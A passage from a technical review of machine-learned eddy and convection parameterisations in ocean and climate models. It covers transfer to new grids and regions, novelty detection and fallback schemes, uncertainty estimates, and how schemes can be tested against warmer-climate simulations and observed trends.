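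When Wilder and colleagues doubled the filter length in the gyre to about 18 km, the jet network's predictions matched the new target, but they caution that it matched for the wrong reasons. The new length is close to the 20.4 km used in the jet, so the network had probably learned to predict the energy below a roughly fixed length, whatever the local grid spacing. Before attributing a low score in a new region to the network, researchers should therefore check that the target is defined the same way there.

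### Removing inputs helps in one place and harms in another

An input can also prevent transfer if the training data lack the values it takes in the new region. In the jet, the ratio of eddy length to grid spacing formed two separate clusters, and many downstream values fell in the gap between them. When Wilder and colleagues retrained the jet network without this ratio, its downstream score rose from 0.39 to about 0.8, nearly the same gain as from adding the subtropical gyre. A network that received only the vorticity did equally well.

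For the network trained on both the jet and the subtropical gyre, however, removing any input lowered the downstream score. The subtropical data had presumably made the ratio useful. The jet network transferred downstream with vorticity as its only input, but removing vorticity produced the one exception mentioned earlier, a network that was not trained on the jet and still scored 0.64 there.

That exception was the only one of seven versions of the network to succeed, so it needs repeating with other random seeds. No choice of inputs made the jet network work in the high-latitude gyre, which is consistent with the target being the problem. The best inputs depended on both the training region and the test region, so a researcher could not have identified them without data from the test region.

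### Using units to set the strength

Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2025), in *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models*, address wrong strength directly. Their network predicts the flux of momentum carried by eddies, from which the host model calculates the acceleration. The input $\mathbf{X}$ consists of 27 numbers that describe how the velocity changes across a block of three by three cells. These velocity gradients have units of 1/s, whereas the flux has units of m²/s². The grid spacing $\Delta$ supplies the missing length, and the only combination with the right units is $\Delta^2$ times a gradient squared. The scheme therefore has the form

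$$\hat{\mathbf{T}} = \Delta^2\,\lVert\mathbf{X}\rVert^2\; f\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{X}}{\lVert\mathbf{X}\rVert}\right), \qquad \lVert\mathbf{X}\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i X_i^2},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{T}}$ is the predicted flux and $f$ the neural network.

The network receives only the pattern of the gradients, as numbers between −1 and 1. The factor in front sets the size of the flux. If the gradients are ten times weaker but have the same pattern, the predicted flux is 100 times smaller. If the grid spacing halves and the gradients stay the same, the flux falls to a quarter. The rescaled input varies less between conditions, as relative humidity does in an atmospheric scheme, but this formula also restores the gradients' magnitude in the output.

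To test this, Perezhogin and colleagues trained one network with the scaling and one without it, both only on CM2.6 data at 5 m depth and 0.9° resolution. The unscaled network received the grid spacing as an ordinary input. On later data of the same kind, both had an R² of 0.81. On a 0.4° grid, whose spacing was outside the training range, they differed sharply:

| Network on the unseen 0.4° grid | Correlation with the truth | R² |
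|---|---|---|
| Without scaling | 0.85 | −2.71 |
| With scaling | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The unscaled network's score combines a good pattern with an excessive strength. If predictions have a correlation $r$ with the truth, $s$ times its spread and the right average, then

$$R^2 = 2rs - s^2.$$

If the predictions had the correct average, $r = 0.85$ and $R^2 = -2.71$ imply that they varied about 2.7 times as much as the true values. An error in the average would also lower $R^2$, so 2.7 is an upper limit. Dividing the predictions by a suitable constant would have removed most of the error, but finding that constant requires data from the new grid.

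The scaling also helped on coarser grids, and at greater depths, where the gradients were about ten times weaker than near the surface. The unscaled network regained its accuracy when its training data included these grids and depths. The scaling thus replaced this extra data, much as climate-invariant inputs do for warm simulations.

The formula assumes that the flux depends only on velocity gradients and grid spacing. Two currents with the same gradients on the same grid therefore get the same flux, even if one flows through water whose density changes much more with depth. Warming alters how density changes with depth, and Perezhogin and colleagues did not test a warmer climate.

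### Moving a scheme into another ocean model

In coupled runs, the strength was again harder to transfer than the pattern. In *Implementation and Evaluation of a Machine Learned Mesoscale Eddy Parameterization*, Zhang, Perezhogin and colleagues (2023) put Guillaumin and Zanna's network into MOM6, a widely used ocean model. They ran it in a two-layer basin with two gyres on a 1/4° grid, using a 1/32° run as the reference. The network had learned only from surface currents, but they also applied it to the deep layer.

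The scheme ran stably without any changes and reduced the typical error in average sea-surface height from 0.278 m to 0.220 m, but its strength was wrong in both layers. The upper layer went from having about 17% too little kinetic energy without the scheme to almost 50% too much with it, while the lower layer still had too little. To match the reference, Zhang and colleagues had to multiply the forcing by 0.78 in the upper layer and by 1.52 in the lower one. On a 1/8° grid, the best factors were 1.33 and 2.29, so a correction found on one grid would have been wrong on the other.

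The network also failed in coastal waters, which its training data excluded. It produced unrealistic stretched eddies along the basin's southern wall. When Zhang and colleagues placed a square island with vertical walls in the path of the jet, adding the network raised the error in sea-surface height from 0.177 m to 0.250 m. Scaling the forcing by a single factor could not fix this, because the forcing was wrong near the walls in particular.

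Perezhogin and colleagues' scaled network needed less adjustment. For coupled runs, they trained a smaller version on data from all their depths and resolutions, then used it on 1/4° grids in two models, an idealised basin with 15 layers and a realistic global ocean. It needed no major retuning between them. In both models it strengthened the eddies and reduced the potential energy stored in sloping layers of water, as intended, but it brought no clear improvement on a 1/2° grid.

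In the global model, several broad measures also moved further from observations, including average temperature and the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation. A conventional eddy scheme had nearly the same effect. The host model's other schemes had probably been compensating for its weak eddies, so even an accurate new scheme can worsen the overall result until modellers retune the others.

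### Calibrated in one ocean, tested in another

Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2026), in *Calibration of a neural network ocean closure*, returned to the 1/2° grid and adjusted 14 numbers in a version of their scheme so that coupled runs matched a fine-grid simulation. They ran many copies of the coarse model with slightly different values, compared the results with the fine simulation, and shifted the values to reduce the error. They calibrated the scheme in the two-layer basin, then tested it in the 15-layer one, which has a current like the one around Antarctica and several other kinds of flow that the simpler basin lacks.

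| Scheme in the 15-layer basin | Reduction in mean-state error | Reduction in variability error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained offline only | 13.4% | 4.4% |
| Also calibrated in the two-layer basin | 41.9% | 20.9% |

The reductions are relative to the coarse model without an eddy scheme. Much of what the scheme learned in the simple basin was evidently useful in the more complex one. But the researchers set the overall strength of both schemes by hand, using the same errors that the table reports, so the test was not completely blind. For the scheme trained offline, the best strength factor was 1.4 in the two-layer basin and 0.5 in the 15-layer one.

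Tuning is still needed with dimensional scaling, which sets only how the flux changes with the gradients and the grid. A coupled scheme also has to offset the friction in its host model, and the offline training data contain no information about that friction. Calibrating directly in the 15-layer basin made the manual step unnecessary and reduced the variability error by a further 28%, but it used 50,000 processor-core hours, compared with 1,000 for calibration in the simple basin.

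### The mirror test

A scheme can also fail in conditions that are physically equivalent to its training data. In *Online learning in idealized ocean gyres*, Maddison (2024) trained a network inside a simple one-layer ocean model, so that training penalised errors in the simulated flow as it evolved. During training, the simulated periods lengthened from 1 to 60 days. Maddison kept the network from each stage and tested the first 24 in two new situations, each with a 24-year run.

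In one test, the wind was 50% stronger and rotated by 30 degrees. Of the 24 networks, 21 ran stably, and the one Maddison examined most closely reproduced the tilt of the jet. Maddison had also increased that network's output by 50% to match the wind, so its predictions did not have to account for the change in strength.

The other situation was a mirror image of the original ocean, with east and west exchanged and the effect of the Earth's rotation reversed. The equations are the same after this change, so a perfect scheme would produce a mirror image of the original flow. Nearly all of the 24 networks had been stable in the original ocean, but in the mirrored one only four simulations ran to the end, and even those produced bent jets or spurious currents. The 24 networks are successive stages of one training run, so they are not independent trials.

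The same check is possible offline, at almost no cost. Let $\zeta$ be a map of vorticity, which changes sign in a mirror, so that the mirrored map is $(M\zeta)(x,y) = -\zeta(-x,y)$. A network $F$ that predicts the change in vorticity should satisfy

$$F(M\zeta) = M F(\zeta).$$

Suppose the network predicts a change of 3 units at some point. It should then predict −3 at the corresponding point of the mirrored map. If it predicts −2 instead, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. This test requires neither a new simulation nor the correct output, because it only compares the network's predictions with each other.

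No real ocean has its rotation reversed in this way, so a scheme that fails this test can still be accurate where it was trained. But the failure suggests that the scheme relies on the orientation of its training flow, for instance on a jet that always leaves from the western side. The reflection that matters in practice swaps north and south, because it turns a southern-hemisphere flow into a northern one. It keeps the values of Wilder and colleagues' three inputs but turns the maps upside down. Their network learned only from southern maps. Flipping the northern jet's maps before the prediction, and flipping the result back, would therefore show whether orientation contributed to the days when the network predicted poorly.

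Researchers can also build the symmetry into a scheme. In their 2025 study, Perezhogin and colleagues trained on rotated and reflected copies of each map, and the version they calibrated in 2026 obeys these symmetries exactly. A scheme that does so will always pass the mirror test, even if it is inaccurate, as one that always predicts zero would be.

Schemes need a separate test for stronger currents. Doubling every velocity in a stored fine-grid map exactly quadruples the true forcing $\mathbf{S}$, which provides a correct answer to test against for currents faster than any in the training data. The same method can't test a scheme for a warmer ocean, because reflecting or rescaling today's currents doesn't reproduce how warming changes the way density varies with depth.

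## Can a running model recognise unfamiliar conditions, and what can it do then?

A running model can detect many unfamiliar conditions and then switch off its learned scheme or give it less weight. This has made some learned schemes more reliable in simulations of today's climate. The main tests did not include a warmer climate, where the detection could fail.

Some detectors compare each new column of air with the training inputs. Others estimate how wrong the scheme's prediction is likely to be. Both kinds must classify one column at a time, within a single time step, so they cannot use measures such as the energy distance, which compare two large sets of conditions.

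### Comparing each column with the training data

In 2022, a group of climate modellers used a network to correct a model with a 200 km grid so that it behaved more like a 3 km simulation of the same year. *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* reports that correcting temperature and humidity worked fairly well, but when the network also corrected the winds, temperature errors grew within the first seven days and the model eventually crashed. The group suspected the usual feedback between a scheme's errors and its later inputs.

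Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, tried to break this feedback by switching the corrections off in unfamiliar columns. The state $x$ of a column then changes at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}x}{\mathrm{d}t} = f + \eta(x)\,g(x),$$

where $f$ is the tendency from the coarse model, $g$ the learned correction, and $\eta$ a detector that gives 1 for a familiar column and 0 for a novel one.

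The simplest detector checks whether each value lies within its training range, so it misses new combinations of familiar values. A detector of this kind that checked only temperature kept the corrected model from crashing, but the model's temperature error was more than twice that of the coarse model without corrections.

A one-class support vector machine draws a tighter boundary around the training data. It is called one-class because it learns only from familiar columns, since nobody has a representative collection of unfamiliar ones. It scores a new column by its similarity to the training columns $x_i$:

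$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{4}{79}.$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$, most of them to zero, so the model has to store only a small share of the training columns. A new column counts as novel if it scores lower than every training column.

In the most successful version, $x$ contains temperature and humidity at 79 levels, or 158 numbers. If each number is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 and a new column differs from a stored one by 0.5 in every number, the squared distance is 39.5 and the exponential is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. If it differs by 1 in every number, the exponential falls to $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, and the stored column adds almost nothing to the score.

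Without a detector, the model with wind corrections crashed after 38 days, when the upper air near the equator warmed rapidly. With this detector, which switched off the corrections in 51% of columns, it ran for the full year. The error in the map of average temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, was 1.53 K, compared with 2.09 K for the coarse model without corrections. The rainfall error was 1.24 mm per day, compared with 1.78 mm per day for the coarse model.

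The researchers later found a simpler cause of the crash. Their code had applied the wind corrections upside down, so the correction for the lowest level acted on the highest. Once they fixed this, the model was stable even without a detector. The detector had been compensating for this error, and in hindsight its rejection of half of all columns was a warning sign.

They repeated the experiment with the corrected code and four random seeds, and also faded out the corrections in the upper atmosphere. These are the average errors in yearly mean maps:

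| Run | Temperature at 200 hPa (K) | Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | Rain (mm/day) | Water vapour in the column (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse model without corrections | 2.48 | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| With corrections | 3.30 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| With corrections and detector | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

The detector now rejected 21% of columns. It made little difference to temperature at 850 hPa and reduced the rainfall error by 8%. Its main benefit was in the upper air and in water vapour, where the corrections alone had made the model worse. It helped the worst seeds most, so results varied less between seeds. A version that received only temperature rejected 5% of columns and did not prevent the upper air from warming. The full detector roughly doubled the computing time for each step.

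Even without learned corrections, the coarse model's own biases soon brought it to a state in which the detector classed about 25% of columns as novel. The detector can therefore switch off corrections where they are most needed.

The networks in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* also had a cruder safeguard, a limit on the size of their outputs. They could not change the temperature by more than 0.002 K per second, about three times the largest value in training. That still allows a change of 173 K per day, so the limit can stop a sudden blow-up but not a slow drift.

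### Predicting the error of a scheme

Switching between a network and a conventional scheme is an older idea. *Compound Parameterization for a Quality Control of Outliers and Larger Errors*, by Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and Belochitski, described a compound parameterisation made up of a conventional code for sunlight, a network that imitated it and ran about 20 times faster, and a second network that predicted the first network's error from the same inputs. Wherever the predicted error exceeded a threshold, the climate model ran the conventional code instead.

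Falling back on the conventional code made medium and large errors about ten times rarer in an offline test. In a 40-year simulation, the model used the conventional code at no more than 0.6% of grid points in any time step, so it lost almost no speed.

The conventional code was an ideal fallback here because it gave exactly the output that the network was meant to imitate. Every rejected column therefore also provided a correct new training example. *Using Machine Learning for Model Physics* (2020) suggests collecting these examples during a run and briefly retraining the network on them, so that it adapts as the climate changes. This would not work for a network that learned from a storm-resolving simulation and falls back on a conventional convection scheme, because retraining on that scheme's output would teach the network the errors it was meant to avoid.

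Compound parameterisations can also help when another part of the model changes. *Effects of cloud microphysics on the universal performance* tested a radiation network in a simulated line of storms with 14 unfamiliar microphysics schemes, which calculate how cloud droplets, ice and rain form. The network's errors in heating and radiation were 8.6 to 41.3% larger than with the microphysics scheme used in training. A compound parameterisation reduced these errors by 26.5 to 50.4%.

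The warning signal can be a physical variable, such as cloud fraction, instead of the output of a second network. *Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator* (2021) tested two versions of a compound parameterisation in a weather model, and the one that used cloud fraction as its measure of uncertainty had the lowest error. Cloud fraction is a sensible signal for a radiation scheme because clouds cause much of the difficulty, but other processes would need their own signals.

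### A network that also estimates its own error

Heuer and colleagues used a single network for both tasks and tested it by moving it from one climate model to another. They trained it on ClimSim and ran it in the ICON model, on a grid of about 160 km. ClimSim's heating rates include radiation, which ICON calculates separately, so they first recalculated the radiative heating and subtracted it to avoid counting it twice.

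For each output, the network gives a prediction $\hat{y}$ and an estimate $\hat{e}$ of how wrong that prediction is. The measure of error is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones:

$$H(a,b) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)^2 & \text{if } |a-b| < 1,\\ |a-b| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Besides the ordinary loss $H(\hat{y}, y)$, training minimises the confidence loss

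$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = H\big(\hat{e},\, H(\hat{y}, y)\big).$$

If a prediction is wrong by 0.6, its Huber loss is 0.18. Estimating that loss as 0.18 gives a confidence loss of zero, and estimating it as 0.08 gives 0.005.

To decide whether an estimate is high, Heuer and colleagues averaged it over all outputs and compared it with the estimates for their validation data. They converted it to a percentile

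$$q = 100\,F_{\text{val}}(\hat{e}),$$

where $F_{\text{val}}(\hat{e})$ is the share of validation samples with an estimate no larger than $\hat{e}$. The percentile determines the weight of the network:

$$\lambda = \frac{p_1 - q}{p_1 - p_0} \qquad \text{for } p_0 \le q \le p_1.$$

Below the threshold $p_0$, the model uses only the network, and above $p_1$ it uses only ICON's conventional convection scheme. Between them, the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0. The tendency that the model applies is

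$$\hat{y}_{\text{mixed}} = \lambda\,\hat{y} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_{\text{conventional}}.$$

If $p_0 = 20$ and $p_1 = 60$, a column whose predicted error is at the 30th percentile has $\lambda = 30/40 = 0.75$, so the mixture is 75% learned and 25% conventional. If the network predicts heating of 4 K per day and the conventional scheme 2 K per day, the model applies 3.5 K per day.

In the coupled runs, the network's weight was close to 1 near the poles and lower in the moist tropics and over mountain ranges such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The network received no information about the height of the ground.

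### Twenty simulated years and the role of noise

Heuer and colleagues first tested combinations of networks and thresholds in one-year simulations. The combination with $p_0 = 10$ and $p_1 = 60$ best matched observed rainfall by latitude. Its error was 0.387 mm per day, compared with 0.491 for the conventional scheme and 0.600 for a network without mixing. They chose it from 181 candidates because of this score, so part of its lead was probably luck.

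In runs of 20 years, from 1979 to 1998, the lead over the conventional scheme almost disappeared, although the networks had also received extra training in the meantime. The results were mixed:

| Error over 20 years | Conventional scheme | Network alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain by latitude (mm/day) | 0.382 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| Map of rain (mm/day) | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| Average air temperature near the surface (K) | +0.50 | +1.03 | −0.26 |
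| Map of air temperature near the surface (K) | 1.37 | 1.88 | 1.54 |

The mixture had the most accurate global average temperature, but its temperature map was less accurate than the conventional scheme's, and its rainfall map was the least accurate of the three. Still, matching the conventional scheme on some measures is a respectable result for a network from another climate model, especially as modellers had tuned ICON to work with its conventional scheme.

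The original schemes became unstable after 1.5 to 3 years. After Heuer and colleagues continued training with random noise added to the inputs, both the mixture and the network alone ran for 20 years without noticeable drift in global temperature, so the mixing was not what kept these runs stable.

Noise helps because it penalises steep responses. Suppose a scheme predicts $\hat{y} = ax_1 + bx_2$, and independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is added to each input. The average squared error becomes

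$$(ax_1 + bx_2 - y)^2 + \sigma^2(a^2 + b^2).$$

If the two inputs are always equal in the training data, slopes of 5 and −3 fit as well as slopes of 1 and 1. But the noise adds $34\sigma^2$ to the squared error in the first case and $2\sigma^2$ in the second, so training favours the smaller slopes. Heuer and colleagues used the Huber loss instead, but the effect should be similar. A scheme with smaller slopes reacts less to its own past errors, which makes runaway growth less likely.

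Smaller slopes are not necessarily correct, however, so training with noisy inputs does not guarantee the right response to warming. The noise also reduces accuracy. Heuer and colleagues began with noise of 5% of each input's standard deviation and adjusted it after each pass through the training data. If R² had fallen by more than 0.2 from its starting value of about 0.89, they reduced the noise by 10%; otherwise, they increased it by 10%.

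### Does the estimated uncertainty rise where the errors do?

The move to ICON provides a first check. If the predicted errors in ICON had been distributed as in the validation data, $q$ would have been spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the average weight would have been $(p_0 + p_1)/200$. The actual weights were much higher:

| Thresholds $p_0$ and $p_1$ | Expected average weight | Average weight in ICON |
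|---|---|---|
| 10 and 60 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 10 and 70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 80 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The network therefore predicted smaller errors in an unfamiliar model than in the one that produced its training data. A measure of unfamiliarity should normally rise after such a move, although ICON may have had more calm columns, for which small errors are realistic. Heuer and colleagues see the high weights as evidence of a considerable shift in the inputs. They also say that the 20-year rainfall results suggest overconfidence outside the training distribution, and that Sanford and colleagues' separate detector might be more reliable there. Heuer and colleagues' method has the advantage of needing no second algorithm.

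An error estimate of this kind mainly reflects which familiar situations are hard to predict. In the tropics, two columns with the same inputs can produce very different amounts of rain, and the tendencies are larger, so the typical error is larger too. The estimate is a poor guide to the error in a column unlike any in the training data. The same network also produces both the prediction and the error estimate, using shared layers for all but the final step, so unfamiliar inputs can distort both.

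Statisticians separate these two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability that the inputs cannot explain, and epistemic uncertainty from a lack of relevant data. One can estimate both by training several networks, each of which predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$. The total variance is then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

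Suppose three networks predict 10, 12 and 14 mm of rain for a familiar column, each with a variance of 9. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is about 2.7. If they predict 6, 12 and 24 mm for a column in a warmer climate, each still with a variance of 9, the wider spread of their predictions raises the epistemic part to 56.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) tested networks that predict El Niño under a climate change scenario. Disagreement between the networks reliably indicated the growth in error as sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds shifted. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became less reliable and behaved counterintuitively. Averaging the networks' predictions also helped more as the shift grew. El Niño prediction uses monthly data and no host model, unlike parameterisation, but the result supports using several networks instead of one network's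 estimate of its own error.

For parameterisations, most of the evidence comes from test data, where researchers compare the spread between several networks' predictions with the error. They group the predictions by spread and calculate the typical error in each group, which should ideally equal the spread. In *Simulating Atmospheric Processes in Earth System Models and Quantifying Uncertainties* (2024), the spread between networks was a useful estimate of the error in heating and moistening near the surface, at least where the spread was small. When the spread was created with dropout instead, it greatly underestimated the error.

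*Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations* (2023) studied schemes for gravity waves, ripples in the air that carry momentum upwards from storms and weather fronts. Each network made 1,000 slightly different predictions for each column of air. In the examples shown, errors were larger where the predictions were more spread out. The spread can therefore be informative, but these examples were selected, so they can't establish how often it is.

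A good match on familiar data does not guarantee a good match in a warmer climate. Networks with the same inputs and training data can also share an error, as the Kaggle designs did when they dried the tropics. And if the inputs leave out CO₂, a higher concentration can change the correct heating without making the column look unusual, so the detectors of Sanford and colleagues would miss this too.

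### How a fallback can distort a projection

Even a perfect detector only replaces the network's errors with those of the conventional scheme. ICON's conventional scheme produces too little rain at the tropical peak and too much drizzle. It receives the most weight in moist, unstable columns, where the heaviest rain falls. Reducing such errors is a main reason for training a network.

For a projection, it matters even more that the weight may change as the climate warms. Suppose the network has a bias $b_N$ and the conventional scheme a bias $b_C$, both the same in every climate. If the average weight is $\lambda_0$ today and $\lambda_w$ in the warm climate, and the biases simply add in proportion to the weights, the error in the simulated change is

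$$(\lambda_w - \lambda_0)(b_N - b_C).$$

If the network produces 0.2 mm per day too much rain and the conventional scheme 0.4 mm per day too little, reducing the network's weight from 0.7 to 0.4 makes the simulated change in rainfall too low by 0.18 mm per day. Either scheme alone would have given the right change, because its constant error would cancel. The effect is less predictable in a real coupled model, because the schemes alter the atmosphere they both respond to.

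The same could happen with the on-off detector of Sanford and colleagues. If the tropics warmed by 4 K, their columns would differ from the training data at most levels, and the detector would probably reject many more of them. Much of the tropics would then return to the uncorrected coarse model. If the scheme used climate-invariant inputs, which can make a warm column resemble a present-day one, some of these rejections might be unnecessary, so the detector should compare columns in the same rescaled form.

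Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that the network's weight may fall in a warmer climate, and that this could change the errors in the simulated response. They still regard this reduction in weight as a key strength of the method. Nobody can produce training data for every possible future climate, and a gradual return to the conventional scheme is safer than an arbitrary extrapolation.

This is a good argument for preventing crashes and gross errors, provided that the network's confidence falls. It is less convincing for the size of a projected change, where a moderate bias that appears only in the warm run can do as much harm. Modellers could at least record the average weight at each latitude in both climates. If it hardly changes, the change in weighting cannot explain much of the simulated response. If it falls sharply, they could repeat the baseline run with the lower weights to show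 how much of the response comes from switching schemes and how much comes from warming.

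## What can a test in a climate nobody has observed be checked against?

Researchers can check a scheme's results in a much warmer climate only against another simulation, because nobody has measured a world 4 K warmer. A pass shows that the scheme agrees with that simulation, which may be wrong about the future. Observations are an independent check, but the warming they cover is still small.

Let $M$ be the tested model's map of rainfall in the warm climate, $R$ the reference simulation's map and $T$ the true map, and let $d$ be the root-mean-square difference between two maps. Then

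$$\left|d(R,T) - d(M,R)\right| \;\le\; d(M,T) \;\le\; d(R,T) + d(M,R).$$

The test measures only the difference between the network and the reference, $d(M,R)$. In the +4 K run of Han and colleagues, this difference was 0.92 mm per day. If the reference were wrong by 1.5 mm per day, the network's true error could be anywhere from 0.58 to 2.42 mm per day. The host model's conventional schemes differed from the reference by almost as much as the network did, so physics-based models also give different results for the warm climate.

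A failure is easier to interpret than a success. If a network trained on a climate model's simulation of the present climate cannot reproduce the same model's simulation of a warmer climate, it has failed to extrapolate, whether or not the model simulates the real climate accurately.

### Weaknesses of the simulated references

The strips of air inside superparameterised models are two-dimensional, so air cannot flow around a storm. In Han and colleagues' reference, each strip was 128 km long, in a cell about 280 km wide at the equator. The embedded models behind ClimSim have a finer spacing of 2 km, but they use simplified formulas for turbulence and for the formation of droplets and ice, so this reference also contains parameterisations. Heuer and colleagues warn that such idealised storms can affect the average humidity and the amount of sunlight that clouds reflect. A network that imitates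 these storms perfectly will reproduce any resulting errors in both climates.

The simulations used in *CERA* have a fine 12 km grid everywhere, but this is still too coarse for ordinary storm clouds, so the modellers rescaled the equations for vertical motion by a factor of 4, which makes storms wider and slower. Each simulation covers 600 days on an ocean-covered planet, and the last 500 days provided the data. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* used the same pair of simulations as one of its three models, so the two papers' results for that model do not independently confirm each other.

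Coarse-grained targets depend on the averaging filter as well as on how researchers compute the tendencies. Heuer and colleagues point out that there is no unique way to choose this filter, and that averaged storm-resolving data do not separate convection cleanly from other processes. The global storm-resolving datasets they considered save the full three-dimensional state only every three hours, and a storm can form and dissipate in that time. Two groups could therefore derive different targets from the same warm simulation, and a scheme might pass against only one set.

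Short reference runs make the comparison noisy. If a yearly average varies from year to year with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent $n$-year averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a tropical location with $\sigma$ = 0.6 mm per day, two five-year runs of the same model would typically differ by about 0.4 mm per day. Part of any measured error therefore comes from random variation in the weather, and comparing two reference runs with different starting conditions would show how much.

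### The standard test: 4 K everywhere

Most of these tests warm the sea surface by 4 K everywhere and leave the sea ice and the composition of the air unchanged. They isolate how the atmosphere and land respond to a warmer sea, which is one part of climate change.

Changing one input at a time can expose errors that a more realistic test would hide. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) examined ACE2-ERA5, a network that replaces the whole atmosphere model and receives both sea temperature and CO₂ as inputs. It reproduced the observed warming over land, but that warming disappeared when they held CO₂ constant. In physics-based models, the warmer sea alone produces most of the land warming. A run in which sea temperature and CO₂ rose together would not have revealed this error.

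A large warming also saves computing time. To measure the change per degree with a standard error $e$, one needs two runs of

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2}{(e\,\Delta)^2}$$

years each, where $\Delta$ is the warming. At 1 K, the runs would have to be 16 times as long as at 4 K, assuming that the response is proportional to the warming.

The test is easy to repeat because many modelling groups have already run it. Chen and colleagues could compare NeuralGCM with seven conventional models that had followed the same protocol. *Embedding machine-learnt sub-grid variability improves climate model biases* cites Qin and colleagues, who compared these runs with simulations that include an ocean and found the runs sufficient for studying climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming. *CERA* calls 4 K of warming a stringent test and notes that a scheme may only need to handle much smaller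 warming in practice. A scheme that fails at 4 K could still be useful for the next few decades.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues object that uniform warming is unrealistic. Real warming has a pattern, and the pattern affects clouds and winds far away. *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025) tested a whole-atmosphere network by warming one patch of sea at a time, by up to 2 K, and comparing the result with the conventional model that the network imitates. The network produced broadly the right changes in the radiation leaving the planet, but when the patch was in a tropical region of rising air, the change in the global energy balance was wrong by 0.4 W/m². Uniform warming combines the effects of all such patches, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. The same test would work for a coupled parameterisation, with its training model as the reference. *Reanalysis-based Global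 Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) applied 2 K patches to a version of the network trained on the historical record, which has no parent model to check the results against.

The direct effects of gases and particles are also too large to ignore. Baxter and colleagues compared two sets of conventional simulations of 1981 to 2014 that used observed sea temperatures, one with changes in greenhouse gases, aerosols and other outside influences and one without. The land warmed by 0.90 K with these changes and 0.60 K without them, so about a third of the warming did not come through the sea. A uniform test leaves out that third, and a scheme without a CO₂ input could pass it.

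### Tests on the observed past

Researchers can test a parameterisation against the observed past by coupling it to its host model, prescribing the observed sea temperatures, and comparing the simulated trends with the observed ones. They cannot score it offline against that past, because no instrument measures subgrid tendencies. If the parameterisation was trained on observations, its training data must exclude the test years.

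The AIMIP comparison by Henn and colleagues, which mostly covers networks that replace the whole atmosphere model, used training data from 1979 to 2014 and test data from 2015 to 2024. Baxter and colleagues found that three models, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5, were 0.85 to 1.1 K too cold over land in the test decade. When Henn and colleagues warmed the sea by 2 and 4 K, the same three gave the least plausible results, in which some land areas cooled, so for these models failure in the observed decade was a good warning of implausible results in a warmer climate.

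A pass on the test decade was less informative than a failure. Two related models, ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen, captured that decade's unusual warmth fairly well. But in the warmer runs they did not reproduce the greater warming of land than sea that appears in physics-based models and has already been observed.

Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, measured how much five of the models disagreed about temperatures over land. The variance between them was 0.73 K² in the training years and 0.69 K² in the test decade, but 1.42 K² with the sea 2 K warmer. The last figure has an uncertainty range of 0.78 to 1.70 K², which depends partly on which models are included. The measure also removes each model's average, so it cannot detect a model that is too cold throughout. Even so, the test decade gave no indication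 that the models would disagree more with the sea 2 K warmer.

The observed change is small. According to Baxter and colleagues, the land warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014, 2.78 times as much as the ocean. The ocean therefore warmed by about 0.35 K, less than a tenth of the 4 K in the standard test. If water vapour increases by 6% per degree, air over the sea gains about 2% more vapour in the observed case and 26% more in the standard test. A scheme with a badly wrong response to humidity could pass a test against the observed change because its error would still be small.

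Some models show an error even under this small shift. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found that AI weather and climate models produced winter temperatures over northern land resembling those of 15 to 20 years earlier. In the climate model they tested, the cold bias was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most.

A model can memorise its training years, so matching them proves little. High above the equator, the wind reverses direction roughly every 14 months. Baxter and colleagues report that cBottle's version of this cycle had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed one up to 2014 and −0.1 afterwards. The observations are not always reliable either. ERA5, the reference in these tests, shows tropical air about 1.5 km up drying until the 1990s, but other reconstructions differ. The drying may be an artefact, in which case a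 model that doesn't reproduce it may be right.

### El Niño as a larger shift

Year-to-year variations can exceed the long-term trend. During a strong El Niño, parts of the tropical Pacific warm by 2 K or more, and the rain moves with the warm water. Chen and colleagues tested this response in NeuralGCM, whose training data covered 2001 to 2018. The two strongest events in their simulations of 1979 to 2014, in 1982–83 and 1997–98, came before the training period.

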